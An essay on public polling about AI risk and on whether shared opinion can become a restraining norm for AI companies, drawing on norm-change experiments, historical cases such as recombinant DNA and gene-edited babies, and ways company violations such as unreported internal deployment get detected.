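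Some survey questions are worded in a way that makes it hard to say no. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a campaign group, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes and 17% said no. A person who thinks such misuse is extremely unlikely should still say yes, because the question is only about what could happen.

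The public's fears also differ from those in some of the statements. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A campaign that covers only loss of control may therefore miss the danger that worries more people.

### Why two polls on the same statement can differ

In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also asked American adults about the extinction statement, which had been released days earlier. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. A July YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, found 70% agreement. Differences between the polls could easily explain the 11-point gap, even if public opinion did not change.

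The answer options can matter most in a poll. Rethink Priorities let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and 12% did. Another 59% agreed, which is 69% of the 85% who took a side. If the undecided had split like everyone else, a poll of the same population with no middle answer could have found almost exactly YouGov's figure. The middle answer could therefore explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that it does. Changing the verb also had some effect. When Rethink Priorities asked the same people whether they supported the statement, the neutral share rose to 18% and opposition fell to 22%.

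The two polls may also have reached different kinds of people. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,407 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They spend a lot of time online and may have heard more about AI than other people. A poll of registered voters would leave out many young people, and the youngest adults disagreed with the statement more than older adults did.

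Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose 50% of young people and 65% of older people agree with a statement. If young people make up 40% of the sample, overall agreement is 59%. If they make up 20% of the population, the pollster gives their answers less weight and reports 62%. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate version, which estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then combines the estimates according to each group's share of the population. No method of this kind can correct for a difference the pollster hasn't measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

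How a poll describes AI can make an even larger difference. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities left out that description, offered more levels of good and harm to choose from, and found that 48% expected more good than harm. It was not certain which of the differences between the polls was responsible.

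### Support for slowing or prohibiting development

Campaign groups often ask people to choose between two visions of AI. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes one such survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. In the first vision, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents the concentration of power, protects children, relationships and privacy, and holds companies accountable. In the second, progress is fast, the country avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first vision by 80% to 10%.

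People who care only about children or only about privacy would probably choose the first vision too, so not all of the 80% are worried about catastrophe. The survey is also less precise than its sample of 1,004 people suggests. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 435 would have. A simple random sample of 1,004 would have a margin of about 3.1 points. Heavy weighting probably explains the difference. In its weighting, FLI accounted for whether respondents were paying attention, which it tested partly with questions about nonexistent politicians.

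Pollsters that aren't advocacy groups find similar majorities when they offer only two choices. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar split in an Axios and Harris poll. Support for caution looks weaker when people can say the pace is about right or they aren't sure, as in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

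| Choices offered | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two broad visions of AI | FLI, February 2026 | 80% human control, 10% fast progress |
| Careful or rapid | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Slow and right, or fast with mistakes | Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% slow, 23% fast |
| Safe development or staying ahead | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
| Too fast, about right, too slow | AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64%, 27%, 8% |
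| The same, plus not sure | Pew, February 2026 | 63%, 19%, 2%, and 16% not sure |
| Four options for what companies should do | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The number of answer choices seems to affect results more than the sponsor does. In two-way questions, between 73% and 80% of respondents choose caution regardless of the sponsor, while a third option attracts people who had no strong preference. The comparison is imperfect because the polls also differ in date and wording. Results can vary even within one firm. In early May 2026, YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, but when it asked a similar question three weeks later, 59% of independents, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats did (YouGov, 2026).

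Sponsorship matters more for how groups describe the options and interpret the answers. FLI published its superintelligence statement in October 2025 with a poll of American adults. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, then claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including any undecided respondents.

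The word "unregulated" probably also put some people off. When Ipsos asked in October 2026 how much the federal government was doing to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and two thirds said not enough. The satisfied minority was four times as large as in FLI's poll, though the polls were a year apart. The two thirds are close to FLI's 64%, so FLI's description of the status quo may have affected the size of the minority more than that of the majority.

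Support for an outright ban varies most across polls. In FLI's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that developing superintelligence should be banned until there is a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The proposals are similar, but FLI asked people only whether they agreed with one proposal, while Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which 47% chose. People in surveys tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement if they see no alternative. "Superintelligence" may also sound more alarming than "powerful AI systems". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A campaign for a total ban therefore shouldn't assume that two thirds of voters firmly support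 it.

Support for safety standards is more solid. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative in its poll. The institute is a campaigning organisation and picked those alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which had no such interest, found that 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, while only 9% were opposed. Because the question mentions slower development, the result is more convincing than agreement with a general principle.

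### How AI ranks against other issues

A large majority may hold an opinion but seldom think about it. In 2023, AI risk was not what pollsters call a salient issue, meaning one that ranks high for people compared with other issues. Rethink Priorities estimated in April of that year that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid. In June, 59% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 68% still worried about AI's effects "only a little bit" or less.

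AI has since risen among the public's concerns. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and India. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or rivalry between countries. But people can worry about AI development because of jobs, schools or fake videos, so the result doesn't show that catastrophic risk now ranks above immigration.

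Ratings of importance are even less informative, because people could call every goal important without choosing between them. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth. Many people also feel little personal harm from AI so far. In Ipsos's October poll, 57% thought AI is bad for society, but 50% thought it is good for them personally.

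It is unclear whether fear of an AI catastrophe changes votes. Data centre construction was the most prominent AI issue in the campaigns for the November 2026 American midterm elections, and 72% of people opposed it in their own community. Data centres are visible, noisy and close to home, and local politicians can block them. Voters who worry about extinction have a harder time finding a candidate to vote for on that issue. When Ipsos asked which party people trusted to handle AI, 49% said neither.

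### What people think others believe

Publicity could have a large effect if Americans were in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Someone who felt alone in wanting AI companies to slow down would then learn that most people agreed. They might become more willing to complain, protest or turn down a job.

The little direct evidence available shows that people slightly overestimate how many others fear extinction from AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people what share of Americans thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while the poll's own estimate of the true share was 9%.

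The difference is small, and Rethink Priorities had to estimate the median from answers in bands of ten percentage points. It had asked the question partly to find out whether people were hiding their own views, since someone afraid of seeming unhinged might still say honestly what they thought everyone else believed. If people were hiding their views, the true share was higher than 9% and the guesses were more accurate than they seemed, but the data can't show whether this happened.

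The question was also about a prediction, whereas a norm depends on what people think companies ought to do. Nobody seems to have asked a national sample how many other Americans want AI companies restrained. A pollster could easily do this by repeating Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards and then asking people to guess the result. If the median guess were 50%, well below the actual 86%, publicity could correct a large error. If it were 80%, people would already know how widely the view is shared.

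Misperception may be more common inside the industry, where the July 2026 employee letter had more support than Mowshowitz and others had expected. That is only an anecdote. A survey of engineers' beliefs about their colleagues would be more useful for predicting a norm among developers than another public poll.

Most Americans know that company leaders have asked for restraint. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Common knowledge also requires people to know that others have heard the news, which this result does not establish.

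### Why a majority opinion is not yet a norm

The polls show that most Americans want AI companies to be careful but suggest that few expect them to be. A norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires that expectation. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, yet a majority believed that somebody would build superhuman AI.

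Distrust of the companies adds to this expectation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people also feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Public concern about AI has not stopped people from using it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI to research topics they are curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. People can use a chatbot and still want stricter rules for the company that makes it, but the company would see no sign in its sales that public disapproval was costing it anything.

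The majority could still restrain companies by electing politicians who pass a law. Without a law, developers can learn little from the polls about what the public would count as a violation. Most people want slower development and independent standards, but the survey questions don't specify which tests a model must pass, how much development should slow, or whether the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

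## Whether shared opinion becomes a rule people follow: experiments and other technologies

A majority can spend years wanting companies to be careful without any company changing what it does. A public statement could most plausibly affect a norm by changing what people believe about one another, and psychologists have studied how those beliefs change. Scientists in other fields have publicly pledged to hold back a dangerous technology, and in some cases enough time has passed to see whether their colleagues complied.

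### A court ruling and beliefs about other people

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed the same 1,063 people five times around the decision (*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*). People's own views didn't change, but their estimates of how many other Americans supported gay marriage rose. According to a later article from the same research group, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist), these estimates rose immediately after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives.

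Before the decision, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Participants read an article about the coming case, and one version said that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage. That version raised perceived support and also made participants' own attitudes more favourable. An institution may therefore sometimes change private opinions too, though there was no sign of this in the panel that lived through the real ruling.

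Supporters of the AI statements hope for an effect like the one in the panel, in which a respected body changes what people think others believe without having to persuade anyone. Later research suggests that the respected body may not matter most. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024) found that people perceived more public support for abortion after the Court removed the constitutional right to it in 2022. People's own opinions again didn't directly change. The findings come from 5,489 interviews held before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak, and after the official decision. Clark and colleagues think that heavy news coverage of opposition to the ruling explains the change in perceived support.

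If so, people learn what others believe mainly from how others react. The celebrations of the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling may have mattered as much as the ruling itself. Engineers would then learn something very different from an expert statement if rival companies changed their plans in response than if the companies praised it and ignored it. A ruling can also provoke resistance. Inverse reports a study which found that in 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias had been falling before the 2015 decision and rose after it.

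These studies are only a rough guide to how a few rival companies would behave. The participants were guessing the views of millions of strangers, so they could learn something from almost any public signal. The heads of a dozen AI developers know one another and can watch what the others release, so they would probably learn less from a statement than their engineers, who number in the thousands and can't ask everyone. The studies also measured beliefs, and participants didn't have to give up money or a lead over a competitor to act on them.

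### How a committed minority overturns a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured the behaviour of 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. The partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

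In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of 6% of the other players used the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, 72% to 100% of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

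Centola and colleagues use a model that helps explain how a quarter of a group can win over the other three quarters. Each player remembers the names that recent partners typed and chooses the one most likely to match. Suppose a player remembers 12 partners, about the memory length that fitted the real subjects, and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. Her chance of switching is less than 0.1% when 15% of the people she meets push that name, but about 1.4%, some 20 times higher, when 25% do. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for the rest, so once the minority is large enough, the conversions accelerate.

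A quarter of a dozen AI developers is three, but three may not be enough, because the players in the naming game wanted only to match and had no reason to prefer the old name. In the earlier two-company example, a company had to be two thirds sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. A player in the naming game with that threshold, who switched only when eight of 12 partners had done so, would switch about a fifth as often.

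The same mechanism could destroy a norm. If four leading companies all held back and one then committed to deploying regardless of what the others did, that company would be 25% of the group.

Centola and colleagues expect the 25% threshold to vary with the setting. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from other research that range from 3.5% to 40%. The experiment's ten small groups are also too few to locate a threshold precisely, so the 25% figure partly reflects chance.

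Another experiment more closely resembles the situation of an engineer who wants her industry to slow down. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) created small societies in which people's preferences gradually turned against the existing norm, but anyone who departed from it alone faced a penalty. For 96% of the societies, a model in which people weigh that penalty against the benefit correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that hurt the group survived. The people who started a change tended to tolerate more risk. Policies that gave the group a shared understanding of what it would gain from change helped it abandon a bad norm.

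That last result is the best experimental support for publicising agreement. It applies where everybody would be better off after the change but each is afraid to go first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* also describes how moving early often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they share reasons to change. Laboratory games can't show whether AI companies are in that position, but the history of other technologies gives some idea.

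### Recombinant DNA: from a letter to federal guidelines

People who think that statements can work without law often cite the biologists who paused their own recombinant DNA research in 1974. This technology joins genes from different species, usually so that bacteria will copy them. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the summer course where she spoke, phoned Berg, alarmed that a cancer gene might spread through the population. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg agreed to wait because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

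Others soon developed easier methods, and in July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

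*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) explains that the letter asked scientists to halt only two types of experiment. One gave bacteria drug resistance that their species didn't already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. For other animal genes, the letter asked only that they not proceed lightly. Scientists could therefore comply without closing their laboratories, and they knew that the conference was coming.

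The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses, so that the participants could concentrate on accidents. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, later complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied microorganisms.

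A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976, within two years of a few scientists' request. The guidelines were specific enough for an inspector to check compliance. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and showers at P4. They also set levels of biological containment, the second of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

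The NIH could enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. The National Library of Medicine's account attributes scientists' compliance to that power and to their sense of professional duty, and adds that they were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* records that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other local governments imposed moratoria, so the library's account goes slightly too far in saying that no local proposals became law.

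### What happened when cloning became valuable

The first serious breach came in early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Axel Ullrich cloned the rat gene in a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan and Yi both treat the original breach as a mistake, but they differ on how the laboratory responded. Cook-Deegan writes that Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the problem on 1 March and destroyed the clones on 19 March. Yi dates the discovery to 4 February and reports that the researchers kept working with the clones afterwards, which is much harder to excuse than the original mistake.

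Ullrich then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and his superiors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach, which became public in the autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the group's speed had made other scientists suspicious, because a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Rumours had also led the university to investigate. A Senate hearing followed, but the main material loss was a few weeks' work, and the laboratory kept its famous result.

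The field had attracted commercial interest by then. In November 1974, four months after the moratorium letter, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The letter was about experiments, so the application broke no promise, but some colleagues wondered about Stanford's motives in claiming the invention while urging everyone else to go slow. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. A visitor to his laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" there.

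Genentech found a legal way around the strictest rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, because the guidelines were meant to guard against unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. Boyer disliked that prospect and hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines didn't cover. The company won the race. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the rules were for. If they were meant to guard against unknown natural fragments, the artificial gene really was safer, and the rules had led a profit-seeking company to a better method. But Genentech had escaped them if their purpose was to slow the industry while society considered the consequences.

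The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than feared. Most scientists had to hold back completely for about seven months and follow demanding rules for a few years. We don't know whether they would have followed a longer or stricter rule once companies were earning money by breaking it.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In 2015 scientists tried something similar for heritable human genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA so that the person's descendants inherit the change. *Trust in Science* points out that the debate followed the same path as the earlier one, from informal conversations to a published call for a halt and then a conference. That December, an international summit in Washington, hosted by the American, British and Chinese academies of science, declared clinical use irresponsible "unless and until"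 researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad consensus in society.

Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on the virus. MIT Technology Review broke the story on 25 November 2018 after finding trial documents online. He had planned to reveal the births himself and had prepared videos, so he was exposed partly because he wanted recognition.

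Several people had known much earlier. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, took part in the project. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised another of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in the spring and replied that he disapproved and didn't want to hear more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford knew of the plan and said afterwards that he had told He it was reckless. Stanford later investigated Porteus and two colleagues and found no misconduct. No one who objected did so publicly before the births.

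In Bicchieri's terms, the normative expectation existed, and He Jiankui had heard it directly from people he respected, but he had not met anyone willing to penalize him for violating it. His confidants may have thought that a private warning was enough or that they were bound by confidentiality, and there was no obvious authority to contact in another country. The summit's wording also gave an ambitious researcher some room to persuade himself that his case met the conditions.

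He Jiankui was severely punished after the first gene-edited children were born. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two of his collaborators. By then, a third gene-edited child had been born. China had only administrative guidelines against what he did, so in 2021 it made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

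The norm against creating gene-edited babies did better than the He Jiankui scandal suggests, if success means that few people broke it. Many fertility clinics could have obtained the tools, but no other such births have been confirmed. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, so others knew what to expect if they did the same. But the technique was also unreliable and offered little profit, which may help explain why others held back. Several investor-backed start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing, which may be the norm's first real commercial test.

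### Mirror bacteria: restraint before anyone can violate it

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed versions, and every known organism uses the same version of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, which recognise invaders partly by molecular shape. They also warned that viruses and other natural enemies might be unable to control the bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that this would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so.

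Some of the 38 had hoped to build a mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards one but gave up the project, and rivals can learn more from that decision than from her signature. In 2025 scientists discussed the question at Asilomar, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference there, and then in Paris and Manchester. The hard part was deciding where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so chemists have good reasons to keep developing some of the tools that somebody would need to build a mirror cell.

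The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that one was probably at least a decade away. No laboratory has had to choose between keeping the commitment and completing the organism, so the case provides little evidence about whether such commitments hold under pressure. It does show that experts can agree early and persuade some of the people most capable of doing the work to stop. This was easier because no company's revenue depended on mirror cells.

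### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though states have had far stronger reasons to break a norm than academic biologists have. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also refrained when its opponent had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that protest movements and non-nuclear states gradually made these weapons abhorrent, so that officials first worried about public reactions and later hardly considered using the weapons at all.

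If she is right, a norm can restrain governments even in wartime. But a leader may also refrain for practical reasons, such as doubt that the weapon would destroy the target, or fear that rivals would use theirs next time. The norm and these practical reasons all lead to the same behaviour, so the long record of restraint doesn't by itself show which of them produced it.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the public shares the norm against using nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the site. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, a majority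 approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to avoid an invasion in which 20,000 Americans would die.

These answers look more like a calculation about consequences than a taboo. They weaken the idea that the public can be relied on to punish leaders who break the taboo. But they don't refute Tannenwald, whose argument is mainly about leaders, because survey respondents bear none of a leader's responsibility.

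### Whether norms hold only where temptation is weak

One possible objection is that all of these norms held because few people badly wanted to break them. AI Impacts has collected cases that might refute this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

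Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises them:

- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive, and American safety rules have raised construction costs about tenfold.
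- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier, but ethics boards and drug companies stayed with the usual methods.

The amounts at stake were enormous, but any one company would have captured only part of them. If a faster vaccine is worth $1 trillion to the world and its maker can capture 1% of that, a maker that holds back gives up $10 billion. It may give up even less, because governments would have bought the vaccine anyway. AI Impacts considers this gap between total value and private gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to strong temptation. The project also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so it can't show how often restraint fails. Its longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes human genetic engineering only as a plausible example that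 the project hasn't investigated.

Recombinant DNA allows a better comparison, because the temptation grew while the people and the subject stayed largely the same. In 1974, with little money at stake, scientists observed a moratorium that they could have broken. In 1977, during the race to produce insulin, one leading laboratory broke a rule and delayed admitting it, and a company redesigned its project to avoid the rules. That supports the sceptic. But the guidelines still had an effect at the height of the race. UCSF destroyed its clones, Boyer changed his plans, and a rival group did some of its work in a high-security laboratory in Britain. Strong temptation made people look for the easiest way to comply, but did not make them ignore the rules entirely.

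The sceptic's claim is therefore too strong, but the norms people kept to best when tempted to break them were backed by an authority. AI Impacts similarly finds that norms are especially powerful when they stop people from defying regulations. Norms without such support can collapse quickly. The taboo on geoengineering research, for example, weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

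A law does not guarantee compliance if nobody can detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had agreed to it but ran a huge secret biological weapons programme anyway.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

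| Case | Who could break the rule | Gain from breaking it | Visibility of a violation | Who could punish | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Biology laboratories, later a few companies | Small at first, then large | Moderate, through rivals and rumour | NIH, by withholding money | No national law; NIH guidelines and some local rules |
| Heritable editing, from 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Fame, with little money so far | Low until the researcher seeks credit | Employers, courts | Specific crime in China from 2021 |
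| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | A few specialised laboratories | Distant | Low in the early steps | Funders, employers | None specific in the first year |
| Nuclear use, since 1945 | Nine states today | Possibly large in a war | Immediate | Other states | No ban that nuclear states accept |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen companies | Very large | High for releases, low for internal use | Governments, staff, customers | Uneven, with much left to voluntary promises |

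The small number of actors is the most hopeful factor for AI. A dozen companies is far fewer than the number of laboratories that could have cloned genes in 1974 or edited embryos in 2018, and the companies' leaders can meet in one room. As with recombinant DNA, many of the people who signed the warnings also do the work, so they can stop it themselves. The number of actors may not stay small, because methods that only the largest companies can afford today tend to become cheaper.

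In most other respects AI resembles the insulin race of 1977 more than the moratorium of 1974. AI companies already have customers, investors and close rivals. They also have no equivalent of the NIH, whose power came from paying for the research. After the American government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, Cook-Deegan writes, the work continued in private clinics, where officials could not control or even monitor it. Frontier AI developers also raise their money privately, so a norm among them would need a different authority, such as a regulator or a supplier they all depend on.

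The gene-editing case is the closest match for internal deployment. In both, a few insiders know in advance, and most of them have personal or professional reasons to keep quiet. Internal deployment is harder to detect because a company can profit from it without announcing it, whereas He Jiankui could become famous only by telling people what he had done. Baronchelli observes that people can deploy AI while leaving virtually no traces. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear power station is obvious, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

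Warnings about superintelligence, like those about mirror bacteria, concern something that does not fully exist yet. But the mirror-life scientists acted before there was an industry to resist them. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to stop companies that have already spent heavily on trying to build it.

The nuclear comparison fits the rivalry between states, and a violation of the nuclear norm is easy to recognize because everybody can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. The AI statements mostly lack such a clear criterion, so companies can argue indefinitely about whether a deployment was reckless unless they first agree on something as definite as a containment level or a required test. Biologists agreed on such standards for their own work in 1976, with help from a funder, about two years after their letter.

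A norm about AI may also have to be more reliable than any of these. He Jiankui's violation harmed three children and their families, and the UCSF breach apparently harmed nobody. But AI Impacts thinks a single AI system might endanger the world. If so, even a norm that restrained AI as successfully as nuclear power has been restrained would not be enough.

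## When violations are detected and reported

He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies stayed secret for months because the people who knew about it said nothing in public. An AI developer could also break a norm against reckless deployment in secret, but some violations are easier to hide than others. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model without the safety report it promised, but they may never find out if it takes the same risk with a model that only its own staff use.

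### What has to be true before anyone can report a violation

Four conditions have to hold before anyone can report a violation:

1. The rule is specific enough for people to agree on whether an act breaks it.
2. The act leaves evidence, such as a gap on a company's website, an entry in a log or a victim.
3. Somebody who did not make the decision can see the evidence and understand it.
4. That person has a safe channel, meaning a way to tell someone who can act on the report without risking a job or a lawsuit.

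The table applies these conditions to three kinds of violation.

| | Missing safety report at a public release | Broken company commitment | Risky internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | Yes, if the company or a law has set a deadline | Often vague | Rare, though some companies' policies now cover internal use |
| Evidence | The report isn't there | Mostly internal records | Internal logs and messages |
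| Who can see it | Anyone | Staff, and outsiders where the company publishes proof | Staff with access to the model |
| Safe channel | Hardly needed | Needed | Essential |

A case from September 2026 shows how easily outsiders can spot a missing report. OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP. Eleven days later, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project could check this without an informant by comparing OpenAI's promise with what the company had published. The complaint is an allegation, and OpenAI may have assessed the risk without publishing the result. But it still put the company under pressure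 to explain itself.

Other broken commitments are harder to prove. A company may promise to test its models thoroughly or to pause if a danger becomes severe, and only its staff can tell whether it kept that promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether developers follow their own safety policies, and argues that they should let outsiders check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews.

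Internal deployment is the hardest to detect. Developers may use their best systems internally for long periods to speed up their research, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that regulators may see none of this use. Outside testing may come too late to help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. If the model was dangerous, OpenAI's staff and anyone whose systems the model could reach had already been exposed to the danger.

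### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

Researchers have checked two sets of voluntary promises many developers made to governments. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight commitments on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

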